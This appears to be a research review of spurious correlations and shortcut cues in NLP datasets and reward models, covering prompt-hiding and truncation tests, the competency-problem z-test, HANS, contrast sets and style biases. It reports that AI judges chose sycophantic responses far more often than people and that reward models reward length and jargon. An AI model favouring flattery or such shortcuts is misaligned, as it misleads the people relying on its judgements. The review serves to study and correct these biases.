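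Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly score solutions on their coherence, and that people overestimate the role of the question. Their swapping result is evidence against the second claim, since a model that ignored the question would have chosen the same solutions as before. The drop to chance is also reasonable, because all eight solutions are wrong answers to the new question and even a perfect judge would have no basis for choosing among them. In a related test, changing only the numbers in a question altered the scores more than deleting the whole question did, particularly on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The models evidently compare the solution with the question when there is one.

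A reward model's accuracy without the prompt does not prove that it relies on an artifact, because fluency, coherence and sound reasoning are all visible in the response alone. This is the main limit of any test that hides the prompt. For example, a reward model can still check the algebra in a response without seeing the question, although it cannot detect when a flawless solution answers a different problem.

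The opposite mistake is also possible. If a reward model prefers responses that repeat the user's words, Mao and colleagues' method would count that preference as prompt-related reward, which training is supposed to strengthen.

### Cutting responses short

Researchers can also hide part of the response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on comparisons that kept only the beginning of each response. A model trained on the first 40% of each response in Skywork's preference dataset scored 76.35% on RewardBench, slightly more than one trained on the complete responses (75.85%). A model trained on the first quarter scored 69.92%.

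The pattern may arise because language models write one word after another, so a response that starts badly tends to continue badly. To test this, Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the human-written replies in SHP. The score was 70.1% with complete replies, 70.6% with the first half and 67.1% with the first quarter, so the pattern also appears in human writing.

They also trained separate reward models on the four kinds of label in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses.

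| Label | Complete responses | First 40% | First 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89% | 90% | 73% |
| Honesty | 87% | 87% | 76% |
| Instruction following | 91% | 86% | 69% |
| Truthfulness | 85% | 84% | 64% |

Helpfulness was no harder to predict from the opening than the other three. If anything, it was easier than instruction following, which lost 5 points when only the first 40% remained. The table has no row for overall preference, so it doesn't show whether helpfulness labels are harder to predict this way than preference labels. GPT-4 may also rate responses differently from human raters.

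A model that sees only the opening of each response could legitimately reach high accuracy, because the first lines often show whether the writer understood the request. It could also rely on a shortcut, such as a stock opening phrase. Length is another possible shortcut, because Qi and colleagues cut every response to the same percentage, which left the longer of two responses still longer. In either case, the model can't have learned to check the parts it never saw. If someone asks for a bug fix and the error is in the last line of the code, the first 40% of the response won't show it.

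### Whether helpfulness scores depend more on the prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mainly study how well reward models select good responses from a whole dataset, across many prompts, but some of their results bear on the difference between helpfulness and preference labels. In one check, they replaced every prompt in HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, with the same generic instruction, which comes close to hiding the prompt. They then measured how closely the difference in score between two responses to the same original prompt still followed the difference in their helpfulness ratings.

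The link weakened in all six reward models, but by very different amounts. The slope fell from 0.52 to 0.07 for URM, but only from 0.30 to 0.23 for Tulu 3. The three models trained on ratings kept between 13% and 56% of their original slope, and the three trained on preferences kept between 22% and 77%. This is at most very weak evidence that training on ratings makes a model depend more on the prompt, because there are only six models and they also differ in their training data.

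Another result seems more decisive than it is. ArmoRM predicts ratings for several attributes, including helpfulness, and merges them into a combined score. On HelpSteer2, the combined score has a "between-prompt variance share" of 0.81 and the helpfulness score has a share of 0.51. This sounds like a measure of how much each score depends on the prompt, but the definition is

share = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

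If two responses to one prompt score 1 and 2, and two responses to another score 11 and 12, nearly all the variance is between prompts and the share is close to 1. Subtracting 10 from both of the higher scores would reduce the share to zero without changing which response wins under either prompt. A model can have a high share without being given the prompt, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. When the generic instruction replaced the prompts, the share for ArmoRM's helpfulness score rose from 0.51 to 0.59. The two shares therefore don't show whether helpfulness scores depend more on the prompt.

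The effect of a wrong prompt is more relevant, and it is about the same for helpfulness as for the combined score. A random prompt lowered ArmoRM's helpfulness score by 3.6 standard deviations and its combined score by 2.3, but these standard deviations include the variation between prompts, which is larger for the combined score and makes its drop look smaller. The variation within prompts is a fairer unit. Dividing each drop by the square root of (1 − share), where the share is the proportion of variance that lies between prompts, gives about 5.1 for helpfulness and 5.3 for the combined score. The combined score is also a mixture of ratings, not a preference label.

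Better evidence comes from small Qwen3 models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained themselves. They used 6,667 HelpSteer2 response pairs that have both helpfulness ratings and a preference label, and trained each version five times. The table shows by how many standard deviations a random prompt lowered the scores.

| Training signal | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
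| Helpfulness ratings (regression) | 2.51 | 2.75 |
| Preferences (Bradley-Terry) | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| Preferences plus the difference in ratings (Bradley-Terry) | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Preferences coded as 1 and 0 (regression) | 0.71 | 1.95 |

At both sizes, a wrong prompt lowered the scores of models trained on ratings more than those of models trained on preference labels. Relative to the variation in scores within prompts, the drop was about 3.1 for ratings and 2.5 for preferences in the smaller models. In the larger models it was about 3.4 and 3.0, and some individual training runs overlapped.

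Regression does not seem to be the reason, because regression on preferences did no better than Bradley-Terry. Adding the difference in ratings to Bradley-Terry training recovered most of the advantage. The named criterion, helpfulness, probably explains little, since the preferred response had the lower helpfulness rating in only 121 pairs. Unlike the preferences, the ratings show how large the difference was. In 1,052 pairs, the two responses had the same helpfulness rating, but a model trained on preferences still had to learn to favour one of them.

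However, a random prompt is easy to recognise as wrong, and the advantage did not carry over to choosing between two responses that were both on topic. The larger models picked the better response 74.5% of the time after training on ratings and 74.8% after training on preferences.

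## Which correlations count as spurious

A cue can predict the label for good reasons, so someone has to decide which cues a model may use. Gardner and colleagues propose the strictest rule, which counts every correlation between a simple feature and the label as spurious if the task requires understanding language.

One of their examples is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It appears mostly in positive reviews, and they accept that a system built only to sort reviews should use it. But people also write "amazing" in complaints, and a competent reader works out the sentiment from the whole text. A model that relies on the word alone has learned a habit of reviewers without learning how words combine. A dataset meant to test understanding should therefore remove the correlation between the word and the label.

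For the mathematics, they assume two labels, y = 0 and y = 1, and features that are either present or absent, such as a word. A task is a competency problem if, for every feature x_i,

p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 0.5

All the information about the label then lies in combinations of features.

### Bias modelled as rejection

Gardner and colleagues use a simple procedure to model how the habits of the people who create datasets bias the data. A person draws an example from an unbiased pool in which the competency assumption holds. If the example contains "amazing" and has a negative label, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Otherwise the person keeps it. The paper concedes that nobody really works like this, but the resulting data have the same kind of bias as real datasets.

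Suppose the person draws 200 examples containing the word, 100 positive and 100 negative. All the positive ones survive, along with 100(1 − r) of the negative ones, so the share of positive examples becomes

p = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 this is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as r approaches 1. The paper derives the same result with a recurrence, because each rejection restarts the procedure, but redrawing does not change the proportions. The word's frequency does not affect the result either.

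If the word occurs n times, the observed share p̂ will differ a little from p by chance. Each occurrence is positive with probability p, so the usual binomial variance applies:

variance of p̂ = p(1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

The formula printed in the paper squares the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² before dividing by n, which appears to be a slip. For r = 0 it gives 1/(16n), while the variance for a fair coin is 1/(4n). The slip does no harm, because the test for artifacts uses the standard formula:

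z = (p̂ − 0.5) / sqrt(0.25 / n)

Here z is the number of standard errors between the observed share and 0.5. Since the test covers every word in a dataset, some harmless words will look biased by chance. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and at a significance level of 1% about 280 of them would be flagged as biased even if none were. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 1% by 28,000, which raises the threshold for z from 2.3 to about 5.

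With a mild bias of r = 0.1, people discard one in ten of the negative examples that contain the word, so positive examples make up an expected 1/1.9, or about 0.526, of those that remain.

| Occurrences of the word | Expected z |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 |

With the same bias, the word would normally pass the test at 1,000 occurrences and fail it at 10,000. More data from the same process makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it, because the observed share converges to 0.526.

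Adding more annotators can help. If their habits differ, Gardner and colleagues expect them to cancel out in a large group. Habits that all annotators share remain, including those that come from the instructions, so adding annotators would not correct a shared preference for long answers.

### Slight leanings in SNLI

SNLI has three labels, so an unbiased word should appear under each a third of the time, but some words are far from this. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) count 2,368 training items with "nobody" that are labelled as contradictions and only 13 with another label. To produce this imbalance by rejecting items from an unbiased pool, workers would have had to discard 99.7% of the "nobody" items that were not contradictions.

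The test also flags very common words that occur only slightly more often with one label than with the others. A word that occurs 100,000 times fails if 34.1% of its occurrences have the same label, compared with 33.3% in an even split. "For" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. Earlier researchers missed these words because they ranked words by how strongly they were associated with a label. They also needed an arbitrary cut-off to exclude rare words, which the z-test makes unnecessary. Among the words that Poliak and colleagues counted, "opposing", which occurs five times, has a z of about 3.2, below the threshold, while "sleeping" has a z of 12.

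A high z is strong evidence that a word is correlated with a label, but the correlation may be too weak to affect a model. Gardner and colleagues tested this by giving trained models a single word as one sentence and leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. They attributed this to RTE's much smaller size, though they also used a different model for it.

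These figures don't show how much "for" and "to" matter. The 50 words probably include blatant cases like "nobody", which could account for much of the average. One-word inputs are also unnatural, as the paper admits, and a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

Serrano and colleagues avoided the second problem by using ordinary test items. For a given word, they compared a model's accuracy on items with the label that usually accompanies the word and on items with a different label. If RoBERTa were not biased towards the usual label, a gap as large as the one they found on SNLI would occur by chance less than once in 10^22 tries. Some of the gap may arise because items with unusual labels can be harder or of poorer quality.

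### Editing and filtering

Once a dataset is biased, its makers can try to repair it with local edits, which are small changes to existing texts followed by new labels. Gardner and colleagues work out when the edited texts will be free of bias. Consider the edited texts that contain a given word. Let e be the probability that the editor added the word, and s the probability that the edit changed the label. The share of these texts with the label y = 1 is then

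p = (1 − r(s − es + e/2)) / (2 − r)

This share equals 0.5 in only three cases: the original data were unbiased (r = 0), the editor always added the word (e = 1), or the edit changed the label half the time (s = 0.5). Only s = 0.5 is a useful target, because an unbiased dataset needs no repair and e = 1 for every word would mean that no edited text kept any of its original words. If r is 0.1 and the editor leaves the word in place but always reverses the label, the share falls from 0.526 to 0.474, an equal bias in the opposite direction.

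They advise changing the label about half the time and checking the edited data for new artifacts. They claim no more because the proof assumes that edits to different words are independent of each other and of the label, which human edits never are. Two sets of edits from an earlier project fit the theory. In yes/no questions about a passage, the median value of s across words was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions failed the test. In film reviews, where s was 1, the edited texts were as biased as the originals.

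But the formula describes only the edited texts. If a developer also keeps the originals, shares of 0.526 and 0.474 average to 0.5, and always reversing the label works well for any word that the editor leaves in place. VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images, applies this principle by pairing each question with a second image for which the answer is different.

The paper's treatment of filtering, which means deleting items that are too easy, is explicitly informal and includes no proof. The paper repeats the z-test on the SNLI items that another method had classed as ambiguous because a model's confidence in the right label fluctuated during training. Far fewer words failed the test than in a random sample of the same size, and the improvement extended to words that lean only slightly towards one label. But almost every item that contains a word like "nobody" has the same label, so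 removing the easy items could remove the word from the dataset.

### How far balancing can go

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that nobody should try to eliminate every such correlation. They start with a toy dataset of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once under each label, so no word on its own predicts the label. A model can still get all four right by memorising the word pairs, but it will then misjudge "not very good" and have to guess at "good".

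To stop this, the dataset's makers would have to balance pairs of words too. But if "not good" were positive as often as negative, the model could not learn what the phrase means. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful point between too little balancing and too much.

Dodge and Smith, who co-wrote the competency paper, later ran into the same difficulty. With Serrano, they weighted each training item to bring thousands of words at once closer to an even split. On SNLI, the average deviation fell from 0.057 to 0.040 for single words but rose from 0.059 to 0.122 for a sample of word pairs. The weighting worked much better on a set of Quora question pairs, where the deviation for single words fell from 0.154 to 0.047. Yet models trained on either weighted dataset still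 showed strong evidence of bias towards the usual labels. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the word pairs let the models recover the old associations. They also point out that giving a few unusual examples more weight does not make those examples more varied.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think full balancing would be harmful even if it were possible. When people are asked who the president of the United States is, they assume the question is about the present, although the answer would be different for 2019 or for the television series *The West Wing*. Readers rely on such defaults because most texts leave out most of their context. A dataset that balanced "president" against every possible name would teach a model to have no default. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

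This objection is stronger against balanced training data than against balanced tests. Gardner and colleagues want to know whether a model understands language, and a default that gives the right answer without any reading makes that harder to tell. A reward model has a practical job, more like sorting film reviews, where a good default has some value.

The same paper suggests letting models decline to answer. A RoBERTa model labelled the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as "positive" with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. A model that must choose a label does no worse by relying on a word like "great". Human raters are in a similar position when they must choose between equally good responses.

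### Information and influence

Gardner and colleagues attribute correlations between words and labels to human bias. Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* that they can arise without such bias. His toy sentences combine a dish, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective.

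Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so 75% of the sentences that mention pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, although replacing it with "sushi" would never change a sentence's sentiment. This correlation is spurious in the classic sense, and a model that relied on it would make errors on reviews from a town where people prefer sushi.

Suppose that positive and negative sentences are equally common, and that 90% of each avoid negation. Then 90% of the sentences with a favourable adjective will be positive. "Delicious" is therefore informative, and the only bias involved is that people say "was delicious" more often than "wasn't disgusting". For both the verb phrase and the adjective to be uninformative, half of all the sentences would have to be negated. Few natural collections of text will come close to that, and a richer grammar would add more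 conditions of the same kind.

Even in that balanced case, adding "not" or swapping the adjective reverses the sentiment. So "not" affects the label in the balanced data despite being uninformative, whereas "pizza" can be informative but has no effect on the label. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from word counts, and Eisenstein concludes that they need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are a threat.

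The competency paper itself relies on such knowledge at one point. In a test on grammar, its z-test flagged the combination of "have" and "of", because a phrase starting with "of" almost never attaches to "have". Gardner and colleagues say that this is not an artifact, since English grammar nearly determines the attachment. The exception is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that all simple correlations are spurious.

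In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a label would change if the feature were different, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. In sentiment classification, a film's title scores low on both, because changing it rarely affects the label. "Not" in NLI scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Removing it from "The differential will not grow" can undo a contradiction, but adding it to a random hypothesis does not reliably create one.

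They call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and they acknowledge that this makes nearly everything in language somewhat spurious. Their distinction between irrelevant features and features that are necessary but not sufficient is more useful. A good model should ignore irrelevant features, but it has to use a necessary one such as "not", and goes wrong only if it then disregards the rest of the sentence.

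Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant feature with a necessary one on MultiNLI. The irrelevant feature was two exclamation marks, which they added to some hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. The necessary feature was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. They grouped the items by each feature, balanced the labels within each group, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. The exclamation marks made little difference. But a model trained only on items with high overlap did poorly on those with low overlap, particularly the entailed ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. Erasing overlap from the model's internal representations also greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest items, while erasing the exclamation marks did not.

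Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, reach a similar position using a measure of how much information about the label a given kind of model can extract. In a set of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text provides 0.649 bits and a list of offensive words provides 0.563, or 87% as much. They consider this both good and bad, because offensive words should help identify some hate speech but should not be nearly enough to identify all of it. So they run two tests, one for whether a feature is useful and another for whether other information is also needed.

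### Changing one thing at a time

Eisenstein's pizza example suggests a causal test, which asks whether the label would change if this feature changed and everything else stayed the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, apply the idea to a model's predictions. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if some property Z had the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

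f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

One of their main examples is a helpfulness judgement. A model predicts how many shoppers voted a product review helpful, and its prediction changes when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". Two things could link a review's sentiment to its votes. Book reviews might be more positive than others, and book buyers might also vote more generously, in which case the sentiment itself has no effect. Or an enthusiastic customer might write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful.

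The difference matters because a fully invariant predictor has to ignore everything the property influences. A model invariant to enthusiasm would also have to ignore the extra detail. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor can discard information that would be useful in every setting. In their view, the analyst must judge whether a given link is spurious.

They also tested what happens when the link between sentiment and helpfulness changes. They set the voting thresholds so that 30% of positive reviews in the training data counted as helpful, compared with 70% of negative ones. An ordinary BERT model did worse than guessing on reviews where the link was reversed, with 80% of positive ones counted as helpful. Models did better on these reviews if training penalised them for giving positive and negative reviews different predictions on average, but they lost some accuracy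 on reviews like those in the training data.

The right penalty depends on whether the text or the label came first, which also separates judged from elicited data. The text causes the label in the review votes, whereas MultiNLI's text was written to fit a label. In elicited data like MultiNLI, a model's predictions should be independent of the property only among items with the same label. When Veitch and colleagues used the wrong penalty on one dataset where the label came first, the model became more sensitive to sentiment. Corrections developed for NLI may therefore not suit feedback on assistants.

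The causal test on a reward model requires altered texts, and language models asked to produce them tend to change more than they should. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) handle this by rewriting every response twice. In one check, they added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the opening vowel affected the reward model's score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that the reward model penalises opening vowels. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typing errors, and the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had no effect.

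The method gives the right answer if rewriting introduces the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions and if these changes simply add to the score. On real reward models, it gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how researchers measured it.

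### Length as a part of helpfulness

Reward model researchers have not agreed on how to classify length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists it among features with no causal influence on the true reward and requires the model to be invariant to it. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response to neutralise wordiness, formatting or tone while keeping the relevant content, then checks whether the reward model still ranks it higher. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) is more permissive about formatting and allows bullet points to earn a reward, but only if the content is relevant to the question.

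Machine learning researchers often disagree about which correlations count as spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few papers that rely on a formal causal definition of "spurious". Researchers tend to object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a person would use, or causes harm. These standards conflict for answer length in human feedback. If raters favour long answers, a reward model that does the same is using a feature that people use, but it will still fail when a user wants a one-line answer.

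None of these papers applies the dispute to the comparison between helpfulness labels and preference labels, so what follows is an inference from them. The competency assumption fits helpfulness poorly because it would require long answers to be helpful no more often than short ones, and many requests need several steps or an explanation. Length resembles the features that Joshi and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient. Cutting a ten-step recipe to two steps usually ruins it, but extra paragraphs don't correct a wrong answer.

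Suppose raters judge 1,000 long and 1,000 short answers to requests for help with a bug, and call an answer helpful only if it contains the fix. If 800 of the long answers and 500 of the short ones contain it, 80% of the long answers are helpful, compared with 65% of all answers. The z-test gives a value of about 10, so length would count as an artifact. But the raters ignored length, so padding the short answers would not have changed any of their labels.

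A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to reward length. If padding an answer raises its score, the model has learned a shortcut that the raters never used. Researchers therefore have to run the causal test separately on the raters and on the model, because a pass for one is not evidence that the other would pass.

It also needs a precise description of the change, because changing an answer's length always changes something else too. The extra words might repeat a point, add a polite closing or explain a term. Repetition should not make an answer more helpful, but an explanation might be what a beginner needs. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable and recommend spelling out the rewrite instruction. For helpfulness, that instruction would have to account for the prompt and, ideally, the person asking.

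A correlation between length and the label is weak evidence about which kind of label is more exposed to shortcuts. The correlation could be equally strong in both because longer answers contained more of what people needed, or stronger in the helpfulness labels because those raters noticed when shorter answers left out steps. Researchers could make a better comparison by giving both groups of raters the same answers, padded and unpadded, and measuring how much the padding changes each kind of label. They could do this even if they disagreed about whether a rater who merely prefers the padded answer has made a mistake.

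## Tests with altered examples

The causal test changes one property of a text and keeps the rest the same, and it works for both classifiers and reward models. Some changes should alter the model's answer, such as swapping who paid whom, and others should not, such as repeating a sentence. If the answer changes when only a cue has changed, the model is using that cue, which correlations in the data cannot prove.

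### Same words, different meaning

"The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". If the judge and the actor are swapped in the premise, the hypothesis no longer follows, although the premise still contains every word of the hypothesis. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match will get the first version right and the second wrong.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to check whether models rely on three tempting but unreliable rules. They generated its 30,000 examples from templates, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of them. They also chose words that made every hypothesis plausible on its own, so that a model couldn't find the answer from the hypothesis alone.

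| Rule: a premise entails... | Example where the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase or clause in it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

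BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, the dataset it learned the task from, but averaged about 55% on HANS, close to chance, because it answered "entailment" nearly every time. It was always wrong when the hypothesis simply swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowd workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed examples (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so their errors probably did not come from the three rules that HANS tests.

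Little in MultiNLI discourages a model from using the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that fit the rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can get them right with a second shortcut based on negation. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT got almost everything on HANS right, but what it learned did not always generalize. When the added examples included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails anything.

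### Edits by experts

HANS can reveal only the shortcuts that its makers suspected. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took a broader approach in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Researchers who knew a dataset well, often its own makers, made small edits to its test items that usually changed the right answer. For example, replacing "once" with "before" in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" reverses the order of events. Because the edits are small, most give-away words remain when the label changes. The editors did not look at a model's answers while they worked, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks.

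An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every version right, including the original. The table shows six of the ten datasets. The scores are accuracies, except for DROP's, which give partial credit.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
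| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or sorting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last column is hard to compare between datasets, because a model has more chances to fail when a set has more edits. The bottom row tests whether a parser attaches a phrase to the right word. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase after "talks" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". Each sentence had one edit. If the parser's successes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460), well above the actual 17.3%. The parser tends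 to attach the phrase to the same word whatever the phrase contains, so when it is right about one version it is usually wrong about the other.

The edited items were not much harder for people. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on them than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can expose a failure but cannot prove that a model has mastered the task, since nobody can write every possible edit.

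### Newer language models

BERT still fails HANS after ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), it correctly classified 9.5% of the non-entailed overlap examples. A method that searches the training data for shortcuts and corrects for them raised this to 54.3% and lowered the MultiNLI score by about a point, although the results varied widely between training runs. Small chat models can also do poorly on HANS. Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

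Larger models do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o without examples, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI. When they added a formal outline of each sentence's meaning, the HANS score rose to 87% but the MultiNLI score fell to 75%. The outlines exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which made the model reject entailment more often. This helps on HANS, where models usually err by accepting entailment too often, so a higher HANS score does not always mean a better model.

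Stronger models also lose less accuracy when a shortcut stops working. *JustLogic* (2025), which presents a test of deduction, reports an overlap cue in its own data. Statements that an argument proves or disproves appear in the argument, whereas "uncertain" statements come from elsewhere. On items where following this cue gives the wrong answer, GPT-4o's accuracy is 55.1%, compared with 65.6% overall. GPT-5.5's accuracy falls less, from 88.8% overall to 83.2% on those items.

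Results on syllogisms are similarly uneven. "All fish can sing, and salmon are fish, so salmon can sing" is a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, and a model that judges by plausibility will reject it. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on whether they recognised validity. Six were right more than 95% of the time, while five scored below 70%.

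Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used a cruder alteration. They deleted every noun from NLI items, which often leaves a human reader unable to choose a label, and measured how much of a model's performance above chance survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy on altered items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

On MultiNLI, where chance is 33%, the accuracy of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, fell from 89% to about 72%, so it kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to fool a model, it kept only 19%.

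Since models may have seen MultiNLI in training, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some followed MultiNLI's instructions, and others followed instructions that ruled out its best-known cues. With nouns removed from the items, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, which removes words like "not" and "never", the seven models tested kept less of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%).

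The same eight models got 93% to 98% of the intact cue-free items right. Evidently they can draw the inference when there is no cue, and can use a cue when there is little else. Deleting the nouns cannot show which of these they do when a complete sentence contains a cue. The two styles also differ in ways other than their cues; for example, the cue-free hypotheses are longer. A single volunteer checked most of the items.

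### Five features of style

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of this kind on reward models and AI judges. It covers length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones).

The test used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewrites form the test pair, as in RATE, the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues. Three people then chose the response they preferred or declared a tie. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the features. The vagueness questions were mostly about language research, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs.

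Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at about 15%, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. The reward models chose the longer response 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the more technical response 47.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people usually rejected it, choosing it only 20.9% of the time.

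The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The human majority is an unreliable standard for some of these features. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a 2-to-1 vote as two thirds, so three raters choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The actual raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, though the option to vote for a tie lowers these scores somewhat. They leaned towards shorter answers overall, but their verdict on any single pair is weak evidence. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, at 85.7%, but those raters knew what the study was about.

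Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the problem in the Skywork collection, which all four reward models had been trained on. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers describe the five features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of human ones. However, the average correlations have opposite signs, 0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, who leaned slightly against the features on the altered pairs.

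Their repair adds new training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, and kept the original winner. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary examples mixed in for structure and jargon, had these effects on the reward models, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
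|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But the repair clearly brought the models closer to people only on vagueness and jargon. The new pairs always put the feature in the losing response, which creates another artifact. The competency paper advises changing the label in about half of all edits to avoid this problem. This artifact does little harm when people dislike the feature. But the reward models had already chosen structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often, so making them choose either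 kind less often could only make the match worse.

### A few hundred biased examples

The skews in the Skywork data may explain the reward models' preferences, but showing that biased data produce a biased model requires changing the data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this for bold text and lists in *From Lists to Emojis*.

The researchers started with comparisons from UltraFeedback and deleted any that contained the format being tested. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses differed only in that format and the formatted one won. They tested each reward model on 200 similar pairs for each format.

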